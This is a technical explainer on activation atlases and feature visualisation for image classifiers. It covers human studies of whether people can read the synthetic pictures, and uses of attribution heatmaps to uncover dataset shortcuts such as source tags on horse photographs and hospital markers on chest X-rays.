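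Inverting the vector at every location of one photograph gives a grid of small pictures. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents such grids for GoogLeNet, which Carter and colleagues call InceptionV1. On a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a heatmap can mark the side of the head as important, while the grid can show that the network detected a floppy ear there. Inversion mainly matches a vector's direction, so the pictures alone don't show how strongly the network responded. The 2018 article therefore sizes each picture by the length of its vector.

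### From one photograph to a million

To build an atlas, Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector from each. They took each vector from a random location in the layer's grid, avoiding the edges, where the border of the image distorts the values. For mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, each vector has 512 numbers.

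The atlas can only include what this sample contains. Mixed4c has 14 × 14 = 196 locations per image. If a feature appears in one image in 1,000 and fills only one location in that image, a million samples will include only about five examples of it. The notebook omits any part of the map with ten or fewer vectors, so the feature would either disappear or blend into its neighbours. Carter and colleagues still found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, presumably for the common features.

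An atlas depends as much on which images are used as on how many. Carter and colleagues used training images to find out what the network had learned from them. They noticed that the people in their atlas had fairly uniform skin colour and suspected that this reflected the training images. Averaging could also contribute, since it hides variation within each group.

Carter and colleagues next arrange the vectors on a flat map using UMAP, which finds each vector's nearest neighbours and looks for a two-dimensional layout that keeps them close together. The notebook uses 20 neighbours and compares vectors by angle, ignoring their length. No flat layout can preserve all the relationships among vectors with 512 entries. A different method, such as t-SNE, or different settings can produce a different map from the same vectors, so little can be concluded from the outline of an atlas or the distances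 across it.

The program then lays a grid over the map, averages the vectors in each cell, and inverts each average to get the cell's picture. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (*TopoAct*, 2019) object that the flat layout can bring together vectors that were not neighbours originally, so averaging them introduces errors. For example, if half the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), their average is (5, 5). The picture would show a mixture of two features, although no image in the cell produced that mixture.

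A clustering algorithm could group the vectors before any flattening, and its averages would by definition lie close to real activations. Carter and colleagues tried three such algorithms but found the pictures worse and less interpretable, and they also wanted a map that people could zoom into. But they judged the pictures by eye, and a clearer picture doesn't help people understand the network better if it shows an average that no image's activations come close to.

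The grid size also has to be chosen, like the width of the bars in a histogram. The interactive atlas on Distill, the online journal that published the article, offers grids from 20 × 20 to 320 × 320. With a million vectors, the coarsest grid averages 2,500 vectors per cell and the finest about 10. Averaging over large cells can hide a rare feature, but small cells produce too many pictures to look through. The whole process takes between several minutes and several hours.

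In the finished atlas of mixed4c, animal heads are at the top left. Below them are fur and backs, then legs and feet, then bare ground, sand and water. Text and people are on the opposite side. Some paths across the map seem meaningful, such as one from a single person to a crowd and another from water through beach to rocky cliffs. These paths are smooth on the flat map but may not be in the original space.

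### Parts, layers and other networks

Each cell of an atlas represents a whole activation vector, so the atlas doesn't show which components make up the vector. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. An atlas can show that combination only if enough sampled images contain it, and even then it doesn't show that the combination is a sum. Two cells on opposite sides of the map may also share a component that the map doesn't reveal. Carter and colleagues consider this loss of information hard to avoid in two dimensions.

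Atlases of different layers don't line up either, because UMAP places similar features at unrelated positions each time. This also makes networks hard to compare. Carter and colleagues say that placing atlases of two slightly different models side by side reveals little, and that atlases therefore don't adequately help researchers improve a model step by step.

Larger differences can still be visible. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, made atlases for two networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 20 and 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Both were 99.0% accurate. The wide network's atlas had separate groups for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, while the narrow network's atlas did not. In similar atlases for small colour photographs, only the wide network's atlas separated cars by colour.

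This alone would be weak evidence, since the groups could depend on the layout. But Gilboa and Gur-Ari also retrained only the last layer of networks of various widths for a new task. Wider networks did much better on the new task, although width made almost no difference on the original one. This supports their conclusion from the atlases that wide networks keep more information about their inputs than the original task requires.

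### The class labels

Carter and colleagues label each cell with the class it supports most. They estimate the contribution of an activation vector $h$ to class $c$ as HiResCAM does before ReLU, multiplying activations by derivatives without Grad-CAM's averaging:

$$h \cdot \nabla_{h} S_c$$

The program computes this for all 1,000 classes and every vector in a cell, then averages the results for each class. It labels the cell with the class that has the highest average.

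In the last layer before the logits, mixed5b, these contributions are exact. Earlier layers require an approximation, and Carter and colleagues also change the gradient to reduce noise. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so the true gradient goes entirely to that value. Carter and colleagues instead divide the gradient among the values in proportion to their size. If the values are 3 and 1 and the gradient is 4, the true gradients are 4 and 0, but the altered ones are 3 and 1.

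*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the same approach and warns that all current attribution methods may be somewhat wrong, though it considers attribution between neighbouring layers reliable. There is some evidence for the method further from the output too. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, added up activation times gradient over whole layers and compared the totals with the logits on ImageNet's validation images. The correlation was close to perfect for most layers, but much worse for the pixels and the earliest layers. (They used the ordinary gradient, and their test checks only the total, so errors at individual locations could still cancel out.)

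Averaging over contexts causes a different problem. Suppose a cell contains vectors for rows of windows. The windows raise the "fireboat" logit by 4 when the picture contains water and lower it by 4 when it contains a road. With equal numbers of both, the average effect on "fireboat" is zero. If the windows always raise the "streetcar" logit by 1, the cell's label will be "streetcar", even though the windows affect "fireboat" four times as much in every picture.

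This is probably part of why labels in early layers are fairly arbitrary. The average attributions there are tiny because a simple texture has no consistent effect on the output, so a small average doesn't prove that the feature is unimportant.

Labels don't name what the pictures show, either. In mixed4c, pictures of water have labels such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus" even though no animal is visible, and pictures of people have labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the network uses people as evidence for the things they wear or hold.

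### Fireboats and atlases for one class

An atlas of all classes contains too much to explain any single class. To study the class "fireboat", Carter and colleagues set each cell's opacity by its contribution to the fireboat logit, so cells that contributed little or counted against the class disappeared.

In mixed4d, a few layers before the end, the cells still visible included clusters of windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". Carter and colleagues made the same kind of map for "streetcar", and it also showed windows, but buildings helped distinguish streetcars from fireboats, which had water around them. They conclude that later layers recognise a fireboat by combining windows, a crane and water.

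This reading is plausible and fits the photographs of fireboats, but Carter and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand. The map also shows only that each feature supports the class on average. It can't show whether the network needs all three together or any two would be enough. Testing that would require pictures of fireboats with the crane or the water removed.

Other classes illustrate how features develop through the network. The cells that support "cabbage" show vague textures in an early layer, generic leaves in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. For "sandbar", sand and water are separate in mixed4c but appear together in mixed5b.

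A class activation atlas removes the vectors that aren't relevant to the class and computes a new layout for the rest. Carter and colleagues generally got better results here with t-SNE than UMAP, perhaps because fewer vectors remain. Google's announcement of the method shows an atlas for "red fox" with pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The atlas for "ibex" includes rocky hillsides as well as horns.

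The atlas for a class depends on which activation vectors count as relevant to it. One option is to keep only vectors that support the class more than any other. This includes weak background features but can exclude important ones. For example, if a vector for a fish adds 5 to the logit of a fish class and 3 to the logit of "snorkel", it won't appear in the "snorkel" atlas, although it is good evidence for a snorkel. The other option is to keep every vector that contributes a lot to the class, even if it supports another class more. This keeps the fish vector but drops weak evidence that appears in many pictures and may add up.

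One map can also show two classes, with the difference between their attributions on the horizontal axis. Like Finer-CAM, this shows what separates similar classes. Carter and colleagues used it to find that adding a baseball to an image can change the classifier's label from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

### Alternatives to the atlas

In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) criticise atlases for ignoring the connections between layers, relying on random samples and being slow to compute. Their system uses all 1.2 million ImageNet training images. It records which channels have the highest peak activations for each image, then counts how often each channel is recorded for each class. It also records which channels in one layer contribute most to each channel in the next. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then selects the most important channels, and the system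 draws them as a network of linked pictures.

Summit's graph for "tench", a kind of fish, includes a channel that responds to hands holding a fish, with links from channels for scales, people and fish. An atlas couldn't show those links. But unlike an atlas, Summit uses single channels, some of which respond to unrelated things. It also selects channels by how strongly they respond to pictures of the class, without using the class's logit. Hands would therefore appear in the graph if tench photographs often contained them, even if they didn't affect the "tench" score. Hohman and colleagues' claim that the prediction depends on the hands may be true, but the graph isn't enough to establish it.

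TopoAct keeps whole activation vectors instead of projecting them onto a flat map. Rathore and colleagues took one vector from each of 300,000 images and sorted them by length into 70 overlapping ranges. Within each range, a clustering algorithm groups vectors that are close together in the original space. When a vector in an overlap belongs to two clusters, the program draws a line between those clusters. The resulting graph has branches and loops.

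In layer mixed4c, one cluster of 381 activation vectors came mostly from pictures of rugby balls, elephants and wigs. Two branches led away from it, one with animal legs and the other with human faces. The seemingly random cluster contained rugby players and elephants, whose pictures show both legs and faces. UMAP and t-SNE maps scattered the vectors from these branches widely. Rathore and colleagues checked the finding with a simpler projection of about 86,000 nearby vectors, in which the branches were separate from the vectors around them.

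That is good evidence that a flat atlas can miss real structure. But TopoAct has its own arbitrary settings, including the overlap between ranges and the distance at which vectors count as neighbours, and the published examples use several combinations of these. It still averages the vectors in each cluster before drawing a picture.

Hamblin and colleagues adapt the atlas to explain a single feature, including what suppresses it. For example, a network may need to suppress its banana detector when a duck's yellow bill would otherwise excite it. Hamblin and colleagues measure how much each channel in an earlier layer raises or lowers the feature, and arrange the images by these attributions instead of by their activations. Two images that contain the same thing but affect the feature in opposite ways can then be placed apart, which reduces the cancellation that affects ordinary cell labels.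 They also run each finished picture through the network and colour its border according to how strongly it excites the feature.

Their method is less reliable under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has channels by letting the features overlap. An unrelated feature can then excite and suppress the banana detector equally, leaving its output unchanged. In the attributions, this looks the same as useful suppression. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in tiny networks. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, different features had large attributions for many of the same images, as superposition would predict.

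Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate overlapping features. They also address the loss of parts in an atlas, because they describe each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Write $x$ for an activation vector. A common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary of features that applies to every image. A vector from a beach image might be three parts sand and two parts water, whereas an atlas would put the mixture in one cell.

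*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this to every layer of three vision transformers and reports 6,600 hand-annotated features. In a blind comparison in every layer, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated the features easier to interpret than single neurons, though features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. The paper shows features with real images and patches, so its ratings don't depend on synthetic pictures.

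The paper also links features across layers and tests whether a small selection of them can reproduce the model's score for a class. In a standard vision transformer, the selected features recovered 94.1% of the score, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 61.4% for selected neurons. The neurons had recovered 26.3% before noisy gradients were corrected, so much of the original gap came from the attribution method. In language models, researchers have since closed a similar gap by using a better attribution method and measuring neurons at a different point.

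Dictionaries depend on their training images and settings too. There is no agreed number of features or value of $k$, and the autoencoders in the 2025 paper could leave almost 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A list of thousands of features also lacks the overview that makes an atlas useful for browsing. As a compromise, Serre Lab's *LENS Project* shows each ImageNet class as a set of concepts, each with a synthetic picture and an importance score. Users can click on a concept to see pieces of real images that activate it.

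## Whether people can read the synthetic images

An activation atlas is useful only if people can tell from its pictures what the network responds to. If a cell looks like a row of windows, the activation vectors used to make it should come from images of something like windows, and the picture should produce activations similar to those from photographs of windows. Researchers have tested how people interpret such pictures, mostly using pictures of single channels or features. They have also run the pictures back through the network and compared the activations with those from photographs.

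### Predicting what a channel responds to

The early experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used InceptionV1, the network in the original atlas. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine pictures that strongly activated one channel and nine that activated it very little. Participants then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel. In some trials the reference pictures were synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were photographs.

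In the main experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference pictures, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople. Channels picked for being easy to interpret were only slightly easier than ones picked at random.

An atlas cell shows one picture and no counterexamples. In the experiment's closest condition, participants saw a single strongly activating picture and scored about 65% when it was synthetic and 73% when it was a photograph. The experiment didn't test atlas cells, which might be easier to read than the synthetic pictures it used, because each cell represents a combination of channels that real images produced and the neighbouring cells provide context.

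The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to photographs. But a participant could also have matched dogs on grass with more dogs on grass, and synthetic images are supposed to be better at showing whether the network is responding to the dogs or the grass.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel, made two copies, and covered a square of each. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes and not to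 its whole face should find this easier.

Each kind of reference picture had its own group of 50 online participants.

| Reference pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures | 66–67% |

The synthetic pictures helped, but no more than the photographs did. A simple rule, picking the copy in which the main object is still visible, scores 63% without any reference pictures. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The fixed square can't neatly cover a small or oddly shaped feature, which may have made the task harder.

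Photographs can be misleading too. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, had language models describe each feature from the five photographs that activated it most. They compared this with a method that uses no photographs, in which they gave the model a blank white image, added the feature to its internal activations, and asked what it saw. Among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most, the descriptions from photographs named an animal in 125 cases where the feature was part of the background, even though heatmaps on the photographs marked where the feature was active. Hiding everything except the active regions cut the number to about 20. These figures don't give an error rate for people, because the descriptions came from language models and the features were selected for their large score differences.

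### Features of vision foundation models

A flaw in the two-choice test inflates its scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran a later version of the test, replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the pictures that activated the feature least to rule out one answer. Part of the 82% and 92% scores in the 2020 experiment may therefore come from elimination. The ranking of photographs above synthetic images probably still holds, because photographs also did better in the conditions without counterexamples.

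Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They used these tasks to study six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled pictures in the usual way, and four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures and then serve as a starting point for many tasks. The researchers extracted each model's features with a sparse autoencoder and, for each of 559 photographs, chose the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction.

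Participants saw one synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that activated it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate model then scored how well each description matched the photographs. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

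| Model | Type | Location score (chance is 50) | Description score (chance is 0.19) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller model | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

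People could read the features of every model well above chance. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features, so people's confidence is poor evidence that they understand a feature.

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. But the location score compares clicks with a heatmap that is assumed to be correct, so the size of the gap depends a lot on which heatmap method is used. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

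Colin and colleagues also conclude that the readability of a model's features is unrelated to how well the model performs, but six models are too few to establish that. One of the correlations was strong (−0.77) and still didn't reach statistical significance. Readability did correlate with how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the picture (a correlation of 0.91 with the location score).

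Everyone in this study saw the synthetic picture together with photographs and heatmaps, so the scores don't show how much the synthetic picture contributed. They also don't show whether people could have understood the synthetic picture alone, as they must when an atlas has no example photographs.

### Pathologists reading an atlas

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested atlas pictures on experts. Their network was UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue, with a simple classifier added on top. One version distinguished nine types of large-bowel tissue, such as fat, muscle, mucus and tumour. Three others distinguished between five, eight and eleven types of cancer, respectively.

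The atlases use the classification token's vectors at layer 14 of 24, laid out with t-SNE and divided into a grid of 10 × 10 cells for the tissue types and 20 × 20 for the cancers. The researchers chose layer 14 after inspecting atlases of all 24 layers. Earlier layers mostly represented simple textures, and later ones split into very specialised groups. The researchers also made class visualisations, which are images that maximise the logit of one class.

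Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real images, class visualisations and atlas pictures independently. The study measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of rater pairs that gave a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures. Four raters form six pairs, so if three call a picture "muscle" and one calls it "stroma" (connective tissue), three of the six pairs agree and the picture's share is 0.5. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the raters used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

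| Pictures | Labels | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue images | nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Atlas pictures | nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Class visualisations | nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas pictures, five-cancer set | four broad groups | 0.82 |
| Atlas pictures, five-cancer set | five subclasses | 0.59 |
| Atlas pictures, eight-cancer set | four broad groups | 0.30 |
| Atlas pictures, eleven-cancer set | seven broad groups | 0.37 |
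| Atlas pictures, eleven-cancer set | eleven subclasses | 0.11 |

If the nine tissue labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 1/9. A kappa of 0.75 would then mean that 78% of the pairs agreed, compared with 63% for the atlas pictures and 39% for the class visualisations. With eleven equally common labels, a kappa of 0.11 would mean that about one pair in five agreed.

The study's abstract contrasts agreement of 0.82 for broad cancer groups with 0.11 for subclasses, but these figures come from different sets of cancers. Finer labels reduced agreement from 0.82 to 0.59 in the five-cancer set and from 0.37 to 0.11 in the eleven-cancer set. The 0.11 may also somewhat understate agreement, since Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for missing labels, was 0.24 for the same images.

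### Hard pictures or hard classes

Gustav and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the classes. They report that pathologists also agreed less about real images where the atlas separated the classes less clearly. Agreement on the broad groups supports this explanation. The five-cancer and eight-cancer sets both reduce to four groups, yet agreement was 0.82 for the five-cancer set and 0.30 for the eight-cancer set, so the number of labels can't be the reason. The groups in the five-cancer set are adenocarcinoma (a cancer of gland-forming tissue), lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, which arise from quite different kinds of cell. Those in the eight-cancer set are all carcinomas and look more alike. Similarly, the broad and fine labels in the five-cancer set differ only in whether colon and rectum adenocarcinomas count as one class or two.

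Class difficulty can't explain the results for the nine tissue types, because the classes were the same for all three kinds of picture and agreement still fell from 0.75 on real images to 0.58 on atlas pictures and 0.31 on class visualisations. Some of the drop for the atlas may be appropriate, since a cell can average vectors from two tissues, and its picture then has no single right label. A class visualisation has one target class, so its lower score is harder to justify.

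The network's accuracy also suggests that the classes alone don't explain the pathologists' disagreement. It was 82% on the five cancers, 85% on the eight and 86% on the eleven, although the pathologists could hardly agree on the atlas pictures for the eleven. The atlas may not show what separates these cancers, either because layer 14 is ten layers from the end or because averaging removed it. The network may also rely on cues that pathologists ignore. For example, the researchers didn't standardise the colours of the cancer images, so differences in staining between laboratories could have helped it.

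Having the pathologists label the real images behind each cell, as well as its synthetic picture, would directly separate the two explanations. If they agreed on the real images but not on the synthetic picture, the picture would be the source of the disagreement.

Kappa measures how well the pathologists agreed with each other, but all four could agree on a reading that has nothing to do with the network. Gustav and colleagues provided a more relevant comparison by also labelling the cells using activations and gradients, much as in the original atlas. For the tissue types, these labels matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists' matched each other. This is good evidence that people's readings of atlas pictures can match what the pictures represent in the network when the classes look clearly different. The match was worse for the finer cancer labels.

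### Whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

If a synthetic picture shows what the network responds to in cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on InceptionV1 with visualisations of its classes. For each layer, they used rank correlation to compare the activations from a visualisation with those from photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza.

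The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The visualisation of a class therefore reaches a high logit through activations that are very different from those for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but argue that it should match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

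That conclusion may be a little too strong. Photographs of cats and pizzas share textures and lighting that a synthetic picture lacks. A visualisation could contain many features of a cat and still score 0, because the missing photographic qualities cancel them out. The result is a good reason not to assume that the network processes photographs and synthetic pictures alike, but it doesn't show that the two have nothing in common.

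The pictures in an atlas differ from these visualisations because their target is an average of activations from real images. If the optimisation succeeds, an atlas picture produces activations similar to that average at the chosen layer, but earlier layers could still respond unusually. The same test would work on atlas cells, by comparing each picture with the photographs whose activations were averaged, at every layer before the chosen one.

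*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why pictures that maximise an activation tend to look unnatural. Optimisation searches for a single best picture, and in a space with many dimensions the best point can be very unlike a typical one. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nearly every sequence that occurs has about 600 heads. The picture that activates a fur detector most strongly may therefore look unlike any fur in the network's training images.

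Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to produce varied, natural-looking pictures that still activate the feature. In a small pilot study with 100 features of a DINOv3 network, four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared meaning. The new method averaged 2.92 and a recent form of activation maximisation averaged 1.92, at similar levels of activation. Judgements by two AI models also favoured the new method. But the raters judged only how clear the meaning was, not whether it was correct. A model trained on photographs can make a picture clearer by adding things the feature doesn't respond to.

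### What the most activating picture leaves out

Even a perfectly natural picture of what excites a unit most would leave a lot about the unit unknown. Suppose one unit's output is 0.9 times the brightness of one pixel plus 0.1 times that of another, and a second unit has the two weights swapped. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, both units give their highest output, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. Feature visualisation therefore produces the same pictures for both units. But when only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

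Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest outputs, and knows those two outputs, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. For any rule that turns this information into predictions $\hat f(x)$ for other inputs, there is a unit $f$ that fits the information and for which

$$\max_x |f(x) - \hat f(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

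Seeing the pictures gives no guaranteed improvement over always guessing the midpoint between the function's maximum and minimum outputs. This holds for neural networks in general, including those trained to fit data, and for much simpler functions, such as those that only increase. Reliable prediction is possible if the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input. If the output is known to change slowly enough, the pictures can at least show whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

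The theorem's standard for success is demanding because it considers the worst possible input, which may be noise that no camera would produce, and the worst unit consistent with the pictures. Borowski's participants did much better than chance with synthetic pictures, so units in a trained network are more predictable than this worst case, at least on photographs that excite them very strongly or very weakly. The theorem also doesn't directly cover an atlas, because an atlas matches many recorded activations instead of showing two extremes. But an atlas still shows only a sample of the network's behaviour.

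Someone with access to a model can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to come up with ideas about a network but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. If an atlas cell seems to show windows, someone following this advice would look at the photographs used to make the cell, then change the windows in some photographs and check whether the network's output changes.

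## Finding shortcuts and dataset bias with heatmaps

When a classifier relies on a shortcut, its heatmaps may be bright in an area unrelated to the label, such as a watermark in the corner. Researchers have found several real shortcuts this way. They usually needed another kind of test to confirm them, and sometimes that test would have been enough on its own.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues give the best-known example of finding dataset bias with Grad-CAM. They took the top 250 pictures of doctors and the top 250 of nurses from an image search engine, and used them to train and validate a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet. The network did well on the validation pictures, which came from the same searches, but its accuracy was only 82% on a test set with the genders balanced in both classes.

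The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles. The network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had about 55 female doctors and 18 male nurses to learn from.

The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the new heatmaps marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. (In the 2016 version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues give the 90% for "a more balanced test set", which leaves some doubt about whether both figures come from the same pictures. The 2019 version describes a single balanced test set.)

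A heatmap that highlights the face doesn't prove that the network was using gender, because the network could have been using age, glasses or a surgical cap. The heatmaps pointed to gender only when combined with the errors and the counts, and the improvement after retraining is the strongest evidence.

Splitting the test results by gender would have exposed the bias without a heatmap and, unlike a heatmap, measured how large it was. A rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 85.5% of the search results but only 50% of the balanced test set. The network scored 82% on the balanced set, so it must have used other evidence too. But if the four groups were the same size and it was right about 95% of the male doctors and female nurses, it was right about only 69% of the female doctors and male nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues don't report this breakdown, although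 balancing a test set by gender requires the same labels.

But someone has to think of gender before they can split the results by it. A heatmap is more useful when nobody has guessed what the shortcut might be.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unsuspected shortcut. On the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, they compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately.

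Heatmaps made with relevance propagation instead of Grad-CAM marked the horse and rider for the deep network, but mainly the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source. The tag was distinctive to horse photographs, so it predicted the label.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but had almost no effect on the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, whether or not the heatmaps were faithful.

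Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people can miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and groups similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm also indicates how clearly the groups separate, so a person can start with the classes where the classifier seems to have several distinct strategies. For horses, SpRAy found four groups:

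- the horse and rider
- the source tag on upright photographs
- the source tag on wide photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the program padded the borders of any that weren't square. For photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed a lot.

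Clustering doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but a person still has to recognise what each group has in common. Clustering also depends on the shortcut producing a distinct pattern. If every horse photograph had the tag in the same corner, the heatmaps might form a single group, and the number of groups wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Hospitals differ in equipment, procedures and how ill their patients are, which gives a network many possible shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

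One study trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| New X-rays used for testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
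| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the mixture, much better than on either hospital system alone. A rule that ranked the mixture's X-rays only by hospital system scored 0.861, so much of the network's score could come from recognising the hospital system. As with gender, splitting the test results by hospital system reveals the problem without a heatmap.

An experiment with the training data gave stronger evidence. When Zech and colleagues selected X-rays so that 5% showed pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network scored 0.739 on a mixture of X-rays from the two and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When they changed the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the mixture but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana X-rays.

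Zech and colleagues made the heatmaps from a separate network they had trained to identify each X-ray's hospital system, which it did almost perfectly for Mount Sinai and the NIH. Some heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right. The token stood out only after the researchers subtracted each heatmap's average, because nearly every other part of the image also supported the right answer. On average, 36 of the 49 locations in the grid were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the shortcut.

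DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined an even worse dataset. Like several groups before them, they took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. They estimated that a network trained on this data lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

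DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the X-ray without COVID-19 and divided them by about 280 for the other. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds.

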